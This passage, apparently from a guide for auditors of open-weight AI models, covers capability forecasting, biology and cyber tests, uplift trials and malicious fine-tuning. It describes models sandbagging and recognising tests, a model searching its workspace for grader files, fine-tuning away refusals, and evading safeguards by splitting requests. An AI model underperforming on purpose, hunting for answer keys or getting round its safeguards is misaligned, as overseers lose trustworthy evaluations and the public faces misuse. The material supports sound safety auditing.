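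Auditors face further obstacles in applying the law to dangerous capabilities. Hundreds of examples of a dangerous task are themselves hazardous, so an auditor would probably use a proxy task and assume that it is closely related to the dangerous one. Fine-tuning on a narrow task may also do little to improve an ability that combines many skills, such as running a long attack. Snell and colleagues also don't know whether the law applies to models with very different designs or to distilled models, which learn from another model's outputs and are common among open-weight models.

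The problem of comparing losses between developers is easier to solve. The team measured the losses of two OpenLLaMA versions, trained on different texts, on the same held-out text and correctly predicted which would acquire the MMLU ability first. An auditor can do the same with any models whose weights are available, but has to account for differences in how they divide text into tokens.

### Forecasts from other developers' models

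An outside auditor who has no access to smaller versions of a model can compare it with hundreds of other open models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compared 77 open models from 21 families, using their scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Three combinations of these scores accounted for about 97 per cent of the variation between models. The first, a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80 per cent alone, and the other two mainly reflected reasoning and programming.

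They then predicted performance on a new task from those three scores:

accuracy ≈ σ(*w*₁*S*₁ + *w*₂*S*₂ + *w*₃*S*₃ + *b*),

where *S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃ are the combined scores, σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and a statistical fit supplies the other numbers. Because every family goes into the same fit, there are many more points along the curve than one developer's three or four models could provide. Some families need more compute than others to reach the same combined scores, but the formula does not use compute, so an auditor can apply it to a model whose developer has published nothing about its training.

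Ruan and colleagues tried this on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. They fitted the curve to weaker models and predicted the stronger ones accurately, often when the weaker models did only slightly better than chance. If the weaker models had all scored at chance, the turning point would have been unknown here too. The predictions the team published in May 2024 also held up well when it checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights.

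The same method predicted, from models at least 10 per cent weaker, how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent carrying out tasks over many steps. The prediction depended heavily on programming scores. An unusually large improvement in programming is therefore a reason for an auditor to run the expensive agent tests as well.

This is probably the forecast that takes an outsider the least work, especially as Ruan and colleagues found that 12 well-chosen models gave nearly the same accuracy as 47. But they studied prompting and simple tools, not fine-tuning, and did not account for contamination, where test questions leak into a model's training data and inflate its scores. Forecasts can also be wrong for models with specialised training. Microsoft's Phi models, which learned from synthetic text, benefited from chain-of-thought prompting much earlier than other families. A model trained heavily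 on virology could similarly exceed a forecast based on general examinations.

### Forecasts of rare behaviour

A test may include a thousand requests while users of a popular service send billions, so a dangerous failure too rare to appear in the test can still occur in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) aims to predict such failures from small samples.

One forecasting method measures each request's elicitation probability, *p*, the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour. A request that produces 100 refusals in a row may still have a *p* of one in 10,000. The method then tracks how the highest *p* grows with the number of requests. For the riskiest requests, a transformed score, −log(−log *p*), rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. The method fits that line to the ten highest scores in the sample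 and extends it to larger numbers of requests.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the riskiest request in a typical 100 succeeds one time in a million (10⁻⁶), and the riskiest in 1,000 succeeds one time in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, and if the trend follows a straight line, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in requests. The riskiest of 10,000 requests would then succeed about one time in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one time in 60. A tester who sent each of the first 1,000 requests once would almost certainly have seen none succeed.

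Jones and colleagues applied this method to several of Anthropic's Claude models, using requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Most of these experiments measured the probability of a specific harmful answer or a telling keyword, because measuring whole answers takes more computation. A smaller experiment with complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku also gave accurate forecasts. The method also worked well for misaligned choices, such as a model choosing to gain power in multiple-choice scenarios.

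*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to estimate very small probabilities by sampling a model's internal activity. An auditor with the weights could use this method directly, and its estimates could be used in these forecasts.

The method is too narrow on its own for auditing open-weight models, though, because it assumes that future requests will resemble the test requests and that the model will stay the same. Attackers adapt their requests and can modify the model. The Claude experiments largely measured how often refusals fail, which matters little once someone has removed the refusals. The forecasts are therefore most useful for estimating accidental harm and casual misuse of the unmodified model.

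### Warning signs inside a model

A model's internals sometimes change before its performance does. In the single-author preprint *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) used one such change to predict when small language models would learn induction, the copying skill used in the last section's repeated-string task. An attention component that focuses on the previous token usually forms before the model learns induction, and Howe treated its formation as a sign that induction would follow.

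Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, identical except for their random seeds. Howe used results from 15 of them to set a 300-step interval for predicting when a skill would appear, and it appeared within that interval in all 15 of the others. The warning typically came 975 steps before the skill appeared, about 15 per cent of the training run. Training loss was just as good for ranking the models by how soon they would learn the skill, but it gave only about 50 steps' warning.

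A good alarm must also not go off when a skill is not coming. Across the experiments, Howe trained 33 negative controls, models that could not learn induction because their training text lacked repetition or because they had only one layer. The alarm did not go off in simple languages, but it went off for all ten controls in a language where attending to the previous token was useful for another reason. Howe removed these false alarms by also requiring an early improvement in the model's copying. Changing the learning rate or batch size more than doubled the warning time in some cases, so Howe replaced the fixed interval with a proportional one, which succeeded in all five runs of a new test.

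The experimental design is unusually careful, but Howe does not claim that the method works for frontier models. Researchers knew what to look for because they had already studied induction in detail, and nobody has identified a comparable precursor for designing a pathogen or breaking into a network. Frontier developers also usually have one training run and no negative controls. Even a reliable precursor would mostly help during training, when it would give the developer time to prepare tests. It would help an auditor less because an auditor with a finished model can test for the ability directly.

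*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, finds that nearly all evidence for such early warnings is retrospective. Researchers usually study a finished model, identify the relevant mechanism and then look for it in earlier checkpoints. The survey recommends that researchers make advance predictions before anyone relies on these signals.

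### Turning forecasts into tests

Of these four methods, only forecasting rare behaviour has been tested directly on dangerous content in large commercial models, and that test concerned refusals more than ability. Snell and colleagues used exams, mathematics, grammar and programming. Ruan and colleagues included GPT-4, but on general agent tasks, and Howe's own models had only two layers. These published studies give no basis for skipping a test of a dangerous capability because the model is forecast to fail it.

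In research on predicting which training texts a model will memorise, Barez and colleagues describe an argument for avoiding missed cases even if that means more false alarms, because a false alarm wastes only a trial run that uses little compute. Similarly, a false alarm in an audit leads to one unnecessary test, while a missed capability may be released with the weights. Auditors should therefore use forecasts mainly to add tests to the list and to decide how much effort each one gets.

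For the hospital scenario, the resulting plan might look like this:

| Ability | Results from earlier models | Forecast | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a convincing message to staff | Most already succeed | Extend the trend | Runs a short test to confirm it, and records cost per message |
| Finding a flaw in unfamiliar software | A few successes in 100 | Compare with other developers' models | Tests with many attempts and good tools |
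| Moving through a network unaided | All fail | Fine-tune earlier models on a safe proxy task | Tests the new model both before and after fine-tuning |
| Adapting when defenders respond | Nobody has a test | None | Builds a test, or asks specialists to judge |

For each forecast, the auditor records a number, a range, and the assumed elicitation budget, and dates the document before anyone tests the new model.

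## Testing the model as it will be released

Once the forecasts are written down and dated, the auditor can test the new model. At this stage, the auditor runs the exact files that the developer plans to publish, without modifying the weights or applying the filters of the developer's online service. If the auditor tests through that service, a blocked answer can be mistaken for a lack of capability.

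Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of this kind in unusual detail. Beam is an open-weight model with about 500 billion weights. Before release, the company tested it for dangers in biology, chemistry, cyber offence and loss of control, mostly alongside other open-weight models. It judged Beam's added risk to be limited in all four areas. The results also show how much scores depend on how the test is set up.

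### Question sets

Written questions are the cheapest test and cover the widest range of topics. Reflection AI gave Beam four sets of biology questions, including the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which has 100 questions on practical laboratory work with dangerous viruses. Each question lists several statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks all the true ones and no others. With four statements, a random guess succeeds about one time in 16. Beam scored 61 per cent, the highest of 13 models. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reports that 31 per cent is enough to beat the median expert answering questions in their own field.

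Beam therefore has knowledge that an attacker might otherwise need to get from a specialist. The test doesn't show whether Beam could plan a whole project, or whether a user could carry one out. It also barely separates the models, since all 13 beat the expert mark and the top five were within a point of each other. A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it can no longer register improvement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), finds that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

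Scores can also be too high because of contamination, which means the test questions were in the model's training data. One way to check for this is to reword the questions. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one model scored 85.2 per cent on the biology part of WMDP, a public set of questions about hazardous knowledge, and 80.1 per cent on a reworded version. The reworded version has 811 questions instead of 1,273, so part of the drop may come from the choice of questions. Private questions are less likely to end up in training data, and Sarma and colleagues recommend keeping some under strict access control and regularly writing new ones.

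For a release decision, a score that is too low is worse than one that is too high, and a trivial problem can lower a score. The software that ran three of Beam's question sets showed models an answer format with a dollar sign as a placeholder. Some models copied the dollar sign into their answers, and the software would have treated those answers as missing if Reflection AI had not removed the sign. Models also got no credit if they ran out of space before answering.

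Refusals also lower scores. Reflection AI marked refusals as wrong answers on those three sets but counted them separately on the fourth, World-Class Biology. Beam refused 4.9 per cent of the questions in that set. Excluding refusals raised its accuracy from 37.9 to 39.8 per cent and moved it from eighth to sixth place.

An auditor who has the weights can avoid refusals on multiple-choice questions. For the chemistry part of WMDP, Reflection AI measured the probability that Beam assigned to each of the letters A to D and took the most probable letter as its answer. Beam did not have to write anything, so it could not refuse or get the format wrong. It scored 62.4 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. But this method gives a model no chance to reason before answering, so it probably understates what models trained to reason can do. An auditor can also run the questions with written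 answers and report both scores.

### Tasks with tools and simulated networks

In a tool task, the model runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tool tasks, recommends that test tasks match steps on a pathway to harm and that models have access to relevant tools. It also calls for precise human baselines and prefers software checks to human or model graders because the software checks are easier to reproduce.

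Reflection AI used two of these tasks. In one, Beam designed DNA fragments that a laboratory could join into a longer sequence, and software checked the designs. Beam passed 23 of 28 completed attempts, or 82 per cent. The company excluded two other attempts that reached the time limit after repeated faulty tool calls. Counting them as failures would lower the score to 77 per cent. Beam had three attempts at each of ten sequences and solved all ten at least once. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, so Beam's pass@3 was 100 per cent.

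The other task tests whether a model can get a hazardous sequence past the screening of DNA orders. Three other models graded the results. Beam averaged 27.9 per cent, but its best attempt at each sequence averaged 51.6 per cent. An attacker would get something like the higher figure if they could tell which attempt was best, and the lower one otherwise.

The graders gave little or no credit to approaches not listed in their scoring guide, and Beam often proposed such approaches. These may well have been useless, but grading this way is a weakness in a test for emergent capabilities, because the writers of a scoring guide cannot list a method that nobody has thought of. A specialist should look at unusual answers before the auditor accepts a low mark.

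Reflection AI also examined records of what the models did during the tasks. Beam had searched its workspace for files whose names suggested graders or expected answers, but found nothing useful. If the workspace had contained an answer key, Beam's score might have reflected its skill at finding the key.

Many cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Reflection AI used 50 unpublished challenges from the security company Irregular, so Beam could not have memorised the solutions. Beam could run up to 1,000 commands per challenge. It solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones. It solved the second-highest number of hard ones among the models tested, but failed the single expert challenge.

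Most of the models solved nearly all the easy challenges. It is odd for a model to fail five of them and still do comparatively well on the hard ones, and a fault in the set-up could explain this. An auditor should find out why those five attempts failed before relying on the total.

A larger test uses a simulated network, or cyber range, in which a model has to carry out a long attack across several machines. This can show whether the model can combine steps it has already managed separately. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that one of its ranges, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. Success in a simulation is weaker evidence than success against a real organisation, as Reflection AI notes about its own challenges, which had planted targets and no active defenders.

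Shorter cyber tasks are already becoming too easy to show the limits of the most capable models. AISI reported in May 2026 that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in its narrower test suite, which take a person up to 12 hours. If an open-weight model did equally well, the auditor would know that it was very capable but not how much harder a task it could complete.

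### Scaffolding and extra computation

Scaffolding, also called a harness, is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Reflection AI ran the cyber challenges with its own general-purpose scaffolding, which it had not tuned for cyber work. It calls the resulting score "a property of the harness as much as of the model". The company expects that better scaffolding would raise the score, but doubts that the increase would change its overall conclusion. An auditor could check this by running the same challenges with scaffolding built for cyberattacks.

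Test results also depend on how much computation the model can use. A model uses tokens as it reasons, issues commands and reads the results, so testers usually set a token limit for each attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with Irregular, reports that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do. No model AISI tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

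The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* also reports that, in the institute's tests, models solved about 8 per cent of the cyber tasks only when they had more than 10 million tokens, and some tasks took 50 million. Raising the limit from one million to ten million tokens increased success on software engineering tasks by about 25 per cent, and extra tokens increased success on mathematical and academic questions by about 22 per cent.

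A low token limit distorts results most for long tasks, because they run out of tokens first. AISI points out that a failure may mean only that the limit was too low. Auditors often most want to know about long tasks, since a serious attack takes many steps.

An auditor can check whether the token budget was large enough by repeating the same tasks with, say, 1, 3, 10 and 30 million tokens. If the success rate levels off after 10 million, the budget was probably large enough for that scaffolding. If it is still rising at 30 million, the auditor should report the result as a lower bound, because a user with the weights can keep going for as long as their hardware and money allow.

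### Capabilities nobody listed

All these tests measure abilities that someone thought to list. To find others, the auditor needs people who can follow up on unexpected results. In expert probing, specialists work with the model freely and can reword a weak prompt or pursue a half-right answer that an automated test would mark wrong. The auditor can give some of them no checklist and ask them to look for anything the model does better than they expected. It helps to include specialists from fields that the standard list of dangers leaves out.

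Expert sessions can also mislead. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) object that these sessions end as soon as the model produces something harmful, so nobody learns whether a person could have used it. Reports also rarely compare the result with what the same person could have done with a search engine. An auditor can address both problems by letting the session continue to a finished plan or working program, and by giving a similar task to specialists who have no model. Even then, an expert with only a few days may not find what thousands of users will find in a month.

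Automated capability discovery tests a wider range of tasks. One model proposes tasks, the model under test attempts them, and a judge scores the results and suggests what to test next. This can produce thousands of tasks at little cost. But the first model may never propose the task that matters. The judge can also mistake a confident wrong answer for a success, so tasks that software can check are the most useful.

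Reflection AI used a similar method to study Beam's behaviour, though not its capabilities. A frontier model acted as the auditor in 16 scenarios. It simulated Beam's tools for up to 60 turns and could go back to try a different approach. The company ran each scenario 20 times and discarded some runs, including those with an invalid set-up. A search for capabilities needs similar checks. An auditor should also repeat any dangerous success with real tools in a sealed environment, because an action that works with a simulated tool may fail with a real one.

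The auditor can also find surprises by comparing the model's scores with the forecasts from the previous stage. If the forecast for a task was 22 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 15 to 30, and the model scores 44 per cent, the auditor flags the task for investigation. But even with a sound forecast, there is a 5 per cent chance that the score will be above the interval, so about ten in 200 such tests will produce a high flag by chance.

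The auditor should retest each flagged task with new questions of the same kind. If chance caused all ten flags, only about one in 20 would recur, so probably at most one false flag would remain. The auditor should also estimate ability from the second score, because the first is likely to be too high when the task was picked for its high score.

This calculation assumes that the forecast interval allows for chance variation in test scores. On a test with 50 questions, a model whose true success rate is 30 per cent will score 44 per cent or more about one time in 40. If the interval covers only the true rate, there will be more than ten false flags.

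Repeating the test cannot correct a bad forecast, because if the forecaster underestimated the model, the model will probably score high again. The auditor should keep the flag even if a better forecaster would have predicted the score.

### What zero successes prove

A score of zero is easy to overinterpret. Suppose a model fails all 60 independent attempts at a task. If its true success rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)^60. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5 per cent:

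*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9 per cent.

At that rate, someone who makes 50 attempts will succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 0.049)^50, or about 92 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of failures.

| Failures in a row | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 50 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 92% |
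| 300 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 1,400 | 0.2% | 10% |

The true rate may be far below the upper bound, or even zero, but 60 failures are not enough to show that. This uncertainty matters most when an attacker can make many attempts quickly and easily recognise a success, as with many attacks on software. In a laboratory, where one attempt can take weeks, the success rate for a single attempt is usually more relevant.

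The calculation also requires the attempts to be independent. If one broken tool caused all 60 failures, another thousand attempts with the same tool would reveal nothing new. The auditor should therefore vary the prompts and scaffolding. The auditor should also record how many steps the model completed in each attempt, because pass/fail scoring doesn't show how close a failed attempt came to succeeding.

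A model can also deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Tse and colleagues warn that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release harder. Reflection AI searched Beam's reasoning and answers for comments that it was being tested, and found them at similar rates in safety tests and ordinary conversations, except in tests of attempts to get round the model's safeguards. The company acknowledges that a model could recognise a test without mentioning it. An auditor can make tasks more realistic, read the model's reasoning, and look for scores that drop when the model learns that a high score would have consequences. None of these checks can rule out sandbagging, so the auditor should treat an unexplained low score as uncertain.

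### From test scores to real harm

Most of these tests are proxies, so the auditor needs evidence that a model that succeeds on them can also cause harm. Uplift is how much a model improves what people can do compared with the tools they already have. The best way to measure uplift is to give some people the model, give others only the usual tools, and compare how well they do.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much language models helped novices in a physical laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). They worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The language models came from Anthropic,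 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and had their safety classifiers switched off.

The main outcome was success at three tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus modified to carry a gene for a fluorescent protein. Four people with language models completed all three tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the language models might have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

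The detailed results favour the language models slightly. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the five tasks into 22 steps, the group with language models had the higher completion rate on 21. In an unplanned analysis of all five tasks combined, the team estimated that language models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42. The interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no effect and a large one.

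The trial had less statistical power than the team intended because so few people finished. Specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12 per cent would succeed with the internet alone and 27 per cent with language models. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore weak evidence that language models made no difference, but reasonable evidence against a very large effect for these novices.

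*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a very different result. Participants answered questions and worked on computer-based biology problems. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts without language models on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. Many of the models were from the same generation as those in the laboratory trial.

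*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests with those from laboratory work. The tasks and measures of success differed here too, but the contrast is consistent with the view that novices gain much more on written tests than in the laboratory. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, language models often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A written answer may be of limited use to someone who has never handled living cells and can't tell whether the answer is right.

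The on-screen scores are still relevant. Zhang and colleagues found that language models alone often outperformed novices using them, so the novices were not getting everything the models could offer. More practised users might gain more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds that organised groups can pool skills and equipment, and recommends reporting uplift separately for different kinds of user. An average for novices is weak evidence of what a trained virologist could do with the same model.

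The laboratory trial is also out of date as a guide to current models, because it ended in August 2025 and most of its sessions took place before GPT-5 came out. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst that frontier models could do or the effect of better tools. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. The trial gives an auditor reason not to equate high test scores with practical ability, but it does not justify ignoring high scores in a newer model.

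Reflection AI ran a smaller trial before releasing Beam. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group 6.6, but one person accounted for about 85 per cent of the Kimi group's total. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero.

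The trial was too limited to support the company's broad conclusion that neither model gives novices material help with biology. It had very few participants, and none of them worked without a model, so it cannot show how much either model helped. It does suggest that Beam was not dramatically more helpful than Kimi K3 to people with no training, which is relevant to how much risk Beam adds to what was already available.

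### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Trials with people are slow and expensive, and developers release new models much faster than researchers can run them. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to predict the uplift from a new model. They define uplift as

*U* = performance with the model / performance without it,

so a value of 2 means that people do twice as well. They would then fit a formula of the form

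*U* ≈ *β*₁*B*₁ + *β*₂*B*₂ + … + *β*ₙ*B*ₙ,

where each *B* is a model's score on a different benchmark and each *β* is a weight estimated from earlier trials. For biology, the benchmarks might include advanced examinations and a test of how reliably the model follows instructions. A tester could then estimate a new version's uplift from cheap tests, and run a trial with people as a spot check or when the estimate passed a set limit.

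Very few trials are available for fitting such a formula. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine entries for public studies of harmful uplift. Four of them give no figure for the effect, and only one has public data. The studies also use different tasks and scoring. A formula that uses several benchmarks could fit so few results almost perfectly and still predict the next one badly.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares the results of Anthropic's trials with experts to scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, another set of laboratory questions. Claude Opus 4 scored about 35 per cent on the test and gave an uplift of 1.82. Opus 4.5 scored about 38 per cent and gave 1.97, just below Anthropic's threshold of 2. A straight line through those two points predicts an uplift of about 2.7 for a model that scores 52 per cent, roughly the score of current frontier models. But Anthropic judged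 the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and found that it made more critical errors.

Beam scored slightly higher than Kimi K3 on both the virology and human pathogen tests, yet the people who used Beam wrote worse plans on average. With ten people in each group, the difference in plans could easily be due to chance, but the result doesn't support the idea that a small difference in test scores predicts a difference in uplift.

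The ratio *U* is hard to use when people almost never succeed without help. If nobody does, *U* is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model has given people a new capability. That is a sensible warning, but a regression cannot use an infinite value, and in a small trial a single success with the model's help could produce one. An auditor should report the two success rates as well as the ratio.

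A formula like this may become useful as more trials with comparable methods are published. For now, it is better suited to deciding which models need a trial than to showing that a model doesn't need one. Vaccaro and colleagues, who also prefer false alarms to missed dangers, ask for trials large enough to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. They want any claim of safety to rest on an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect of that size. By that standard, the trial by Hong and colleagues could rule out a fivefold increase in its participants' success, but not a doubling.

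## Testing the model after hostile fine-tuning

On one of OpenAI's biology tests, gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused every question. After further training, a copy of the model beat the human experts, who scored about 20 per cent. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested both versions before it published the weights in August 2025. An auditor who tested only the unmodified model would have reported the zero, but anyone who downloads the weights can train the model towards the higher score.

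Wallace and colleagues call their method malicious fine-tuning. The auditor trains a copy of the model as an attacker would, then repeats the tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that people adapt open models to their own purposes, so a test should cover the changes an attacker could feasibly make. The modified copy is itself dangerous. OpenAI did not release its copies and published only an outline of the training.

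### Ending refusals and raising skill

An attacker might fine-tune a model to stop it refusing, or to make it better at a dangerous task. Auditors should test the two separately because they take very different resources.

Removing a model's refusals takes few resources and leaves most of its ability intact. Wallace and colleagues brought gpt-oss's refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero with little loss in its score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The GPQA score matters because a compliant model is useless to an attacker if its answers are incoherent. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a study of defences against malicious fine-tuning, counts an attack as successful only if the model both complies and keeps its general capability.

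Removing refusals also has a greater effect as models get larger. In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, the safety research organisation FAR.AI tested five of Meta's Llama models, with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights, and multiplied each model's accuracy on dangerous questions by its compliance rate. With the safeguards removed, the product grew with model size because the larger models answered the questions more accurately.

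Raising a model's skill takes more work because the attacker needs suitable practice tasks, a way to mark the model's answers, and much more computing time. Wallace and colleagues point out that dangerous skills may also improve without an attacker, as a by-product of training a model for ordinary science or security work.

If the auditor does everything at once, nobody can tell which change raised the score. It is better to test after each change, as in this example with invented numbers:

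| Version of the model | Score | Who could get this result |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 2% | Anyone |
| Refusals removed | 30% | Anyone who downloads a copy that someone else has modified |
| Refusals removed, with a web browser | 38% | Someone who can set up simple scaffolding |
| The same, after training on similar tasks | 43% | A team with money, data and experience of training models |

Here an expensive training run adds only five points, and most of the danger comes from a version that people could use without knowing how to train a model. If the score in the last row had instead risen from 38 to 80 per cent, the risk would depend on how many teams could afford the training and whether one of them would publish the result.

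### Choosing the attacker to imitate

More money, data and time can nearly always improve a model a little, so the auditor needs a stopping point. *Gradient Immunity* (2026), a proposal for protecting part of a model's weights, offers one upper limit. It excludes attackers with far greater resources from its threat model because they could train or heavily repurpose a separate model, which would make protecting the released one less important. Below that limit, the auditor has to choose which attacker to imitate.

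Developers' published policies are not much help in defining the attacker. For *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, James Zhang (2026) collected every description of an attacker in the safety policies of twelve developers. The AI company Magic gave one of the most exact: a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Others wrote only of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker at all. Major developers of open-weight models such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely published no descriptions.

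Zhang proposes that developers describe each attacker by six attributes, each with four or five tiers. The table compares the lowest and highest tiers with the attacker that Wallace and colleagues assumed for gpt-oss.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Attacker assumed for gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Prompts a model through existing interfaces | Does what the field had thought impossible | Skilled at training models |
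| Prior domain knowledge | None | Intuitive mastery | Enough to collect specialist data |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 or more | Not stated |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, permanent facilities | Strong systems for reinforcement learning |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | Seven figures in computing time |
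| Time horizon | Under a day | Over six months | Not stated |

Zhang based the financial tiers on what attackers have spent. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. The ransomware group Conti falls in the $1 million to $10 million tier, where Zhang also puts fine-tuning on the scale of the gpt-oss study. That budget is large for a terrorist cell, ordinary for a large criminal gang and small for a government, so an auditor may need to assume a different attacker for each danger.

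These tiers have limits. Zhang calls the top financial tier preliminary because few cases are on record. The time tiers combine data on how long terrorists planned with data on how long hackers stayed inside a network before anyone noticed, which are different phases of an attack. Past spending is also a weak guide to the cost of future attacks if AI makes them cheaper.

Wallace and colleagues assume that their attacker lacks the expertise and computing power to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The assumption about computing power is less certain for an attacker with a large budget. According to OpenAI, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost about $4.2 million at $2 an hour, the price used earlier for Olmo 3. An attacker with $1 million could buy about a quarter of that time, and one with $5 million could buy all of it. At the upper end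 of a seven-figure budget, the main obstacles are therefore expertise, data and the cost of failed experiments.

The profile should have a separate entry for data, though it is not one of Zhang's attributes. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), which concerns models trained on biological sequences, assumes an attacker who fine-tunes on public datasets. Wallace and colleagues also used OpenAI's private data, and they note that assembling some of it probably took more expertise than a novice has. Two auditors with the same budget could get quite different results if only one has specialist data.

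The person who fine-tunes a model need not be the person who uses it. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology, working alone with less than $1,000 and a few months. In Zhang's scheme, this person has far too little technical skill to change a model's weights, but could download a version that someone else has changed. The auditor should therefore imitate a skilled team when modifying the model, and then ask what a less skilled person could do with the result. For the researcher, who already knows the biology, Zhang suggests testing the model's help with planning more than its recall of facts.

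Zhang also wants developers to commit to a profile before testing, as medical researchers commit to an analysis plan before a trial. Otherwise, an auditor might make some choices for convenience, such as whether to report success within five attempts or a hundred.

### How OpenAI set up the gpt-oss test

Wallace and colleagues tested whether a fine-tuned gpt-oss would be more dangerous than the models people could already use, and how far stronger elicitation could raise its scores. They trained a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b on biology and cyber offence, mostly using reinforcement learning with the same in-house methods that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

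In biology, they trained the model to use a web browser while it reasoned, on a mix of public and private tasks. In cyber offence, they gave it a browser and a terminal with security tools installed, and trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

They compared the results with three kinds of baseline:

- OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged to be below its High capability threshold. In biology, High means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.
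- Three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, none of which the team fine-tuned. To estimate what browsing would add to R1, they tested Perplexity's Deep Research, a service that appears to be built on it.
- Human experts, where a test had an expert score.

For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that does not refuse. This stood in for what an attacker might get out of a closed model by evading its safeguards or splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. For the cyber tests, they used the ordinary version of o3 because it refused only 0.7 per cent of the time.

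To avoid contaminating the cyber test, the team kept the professional competition challenges for the final test. It trained the model on high-school, university and some uncategorised challenges, and used a public set called Cybench to decide when to stop training. People post solutions to old challenges online, so the model could also have cheated by browsing. The team blocked every site it could find that carried solutions, along with any page that contained the hidden text the model was looking for, and saw no cheating.

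### Results in biology

Fine-tuning raised gpt-oss's scores on many biology tests. The table shows how the fine-tuned model compared with the others on OpenAI's four main ones.

| Test | What the model has to do | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Answer questions on know-how that specialists rarely write down | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
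| ProtocolQA | Find mistakes in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
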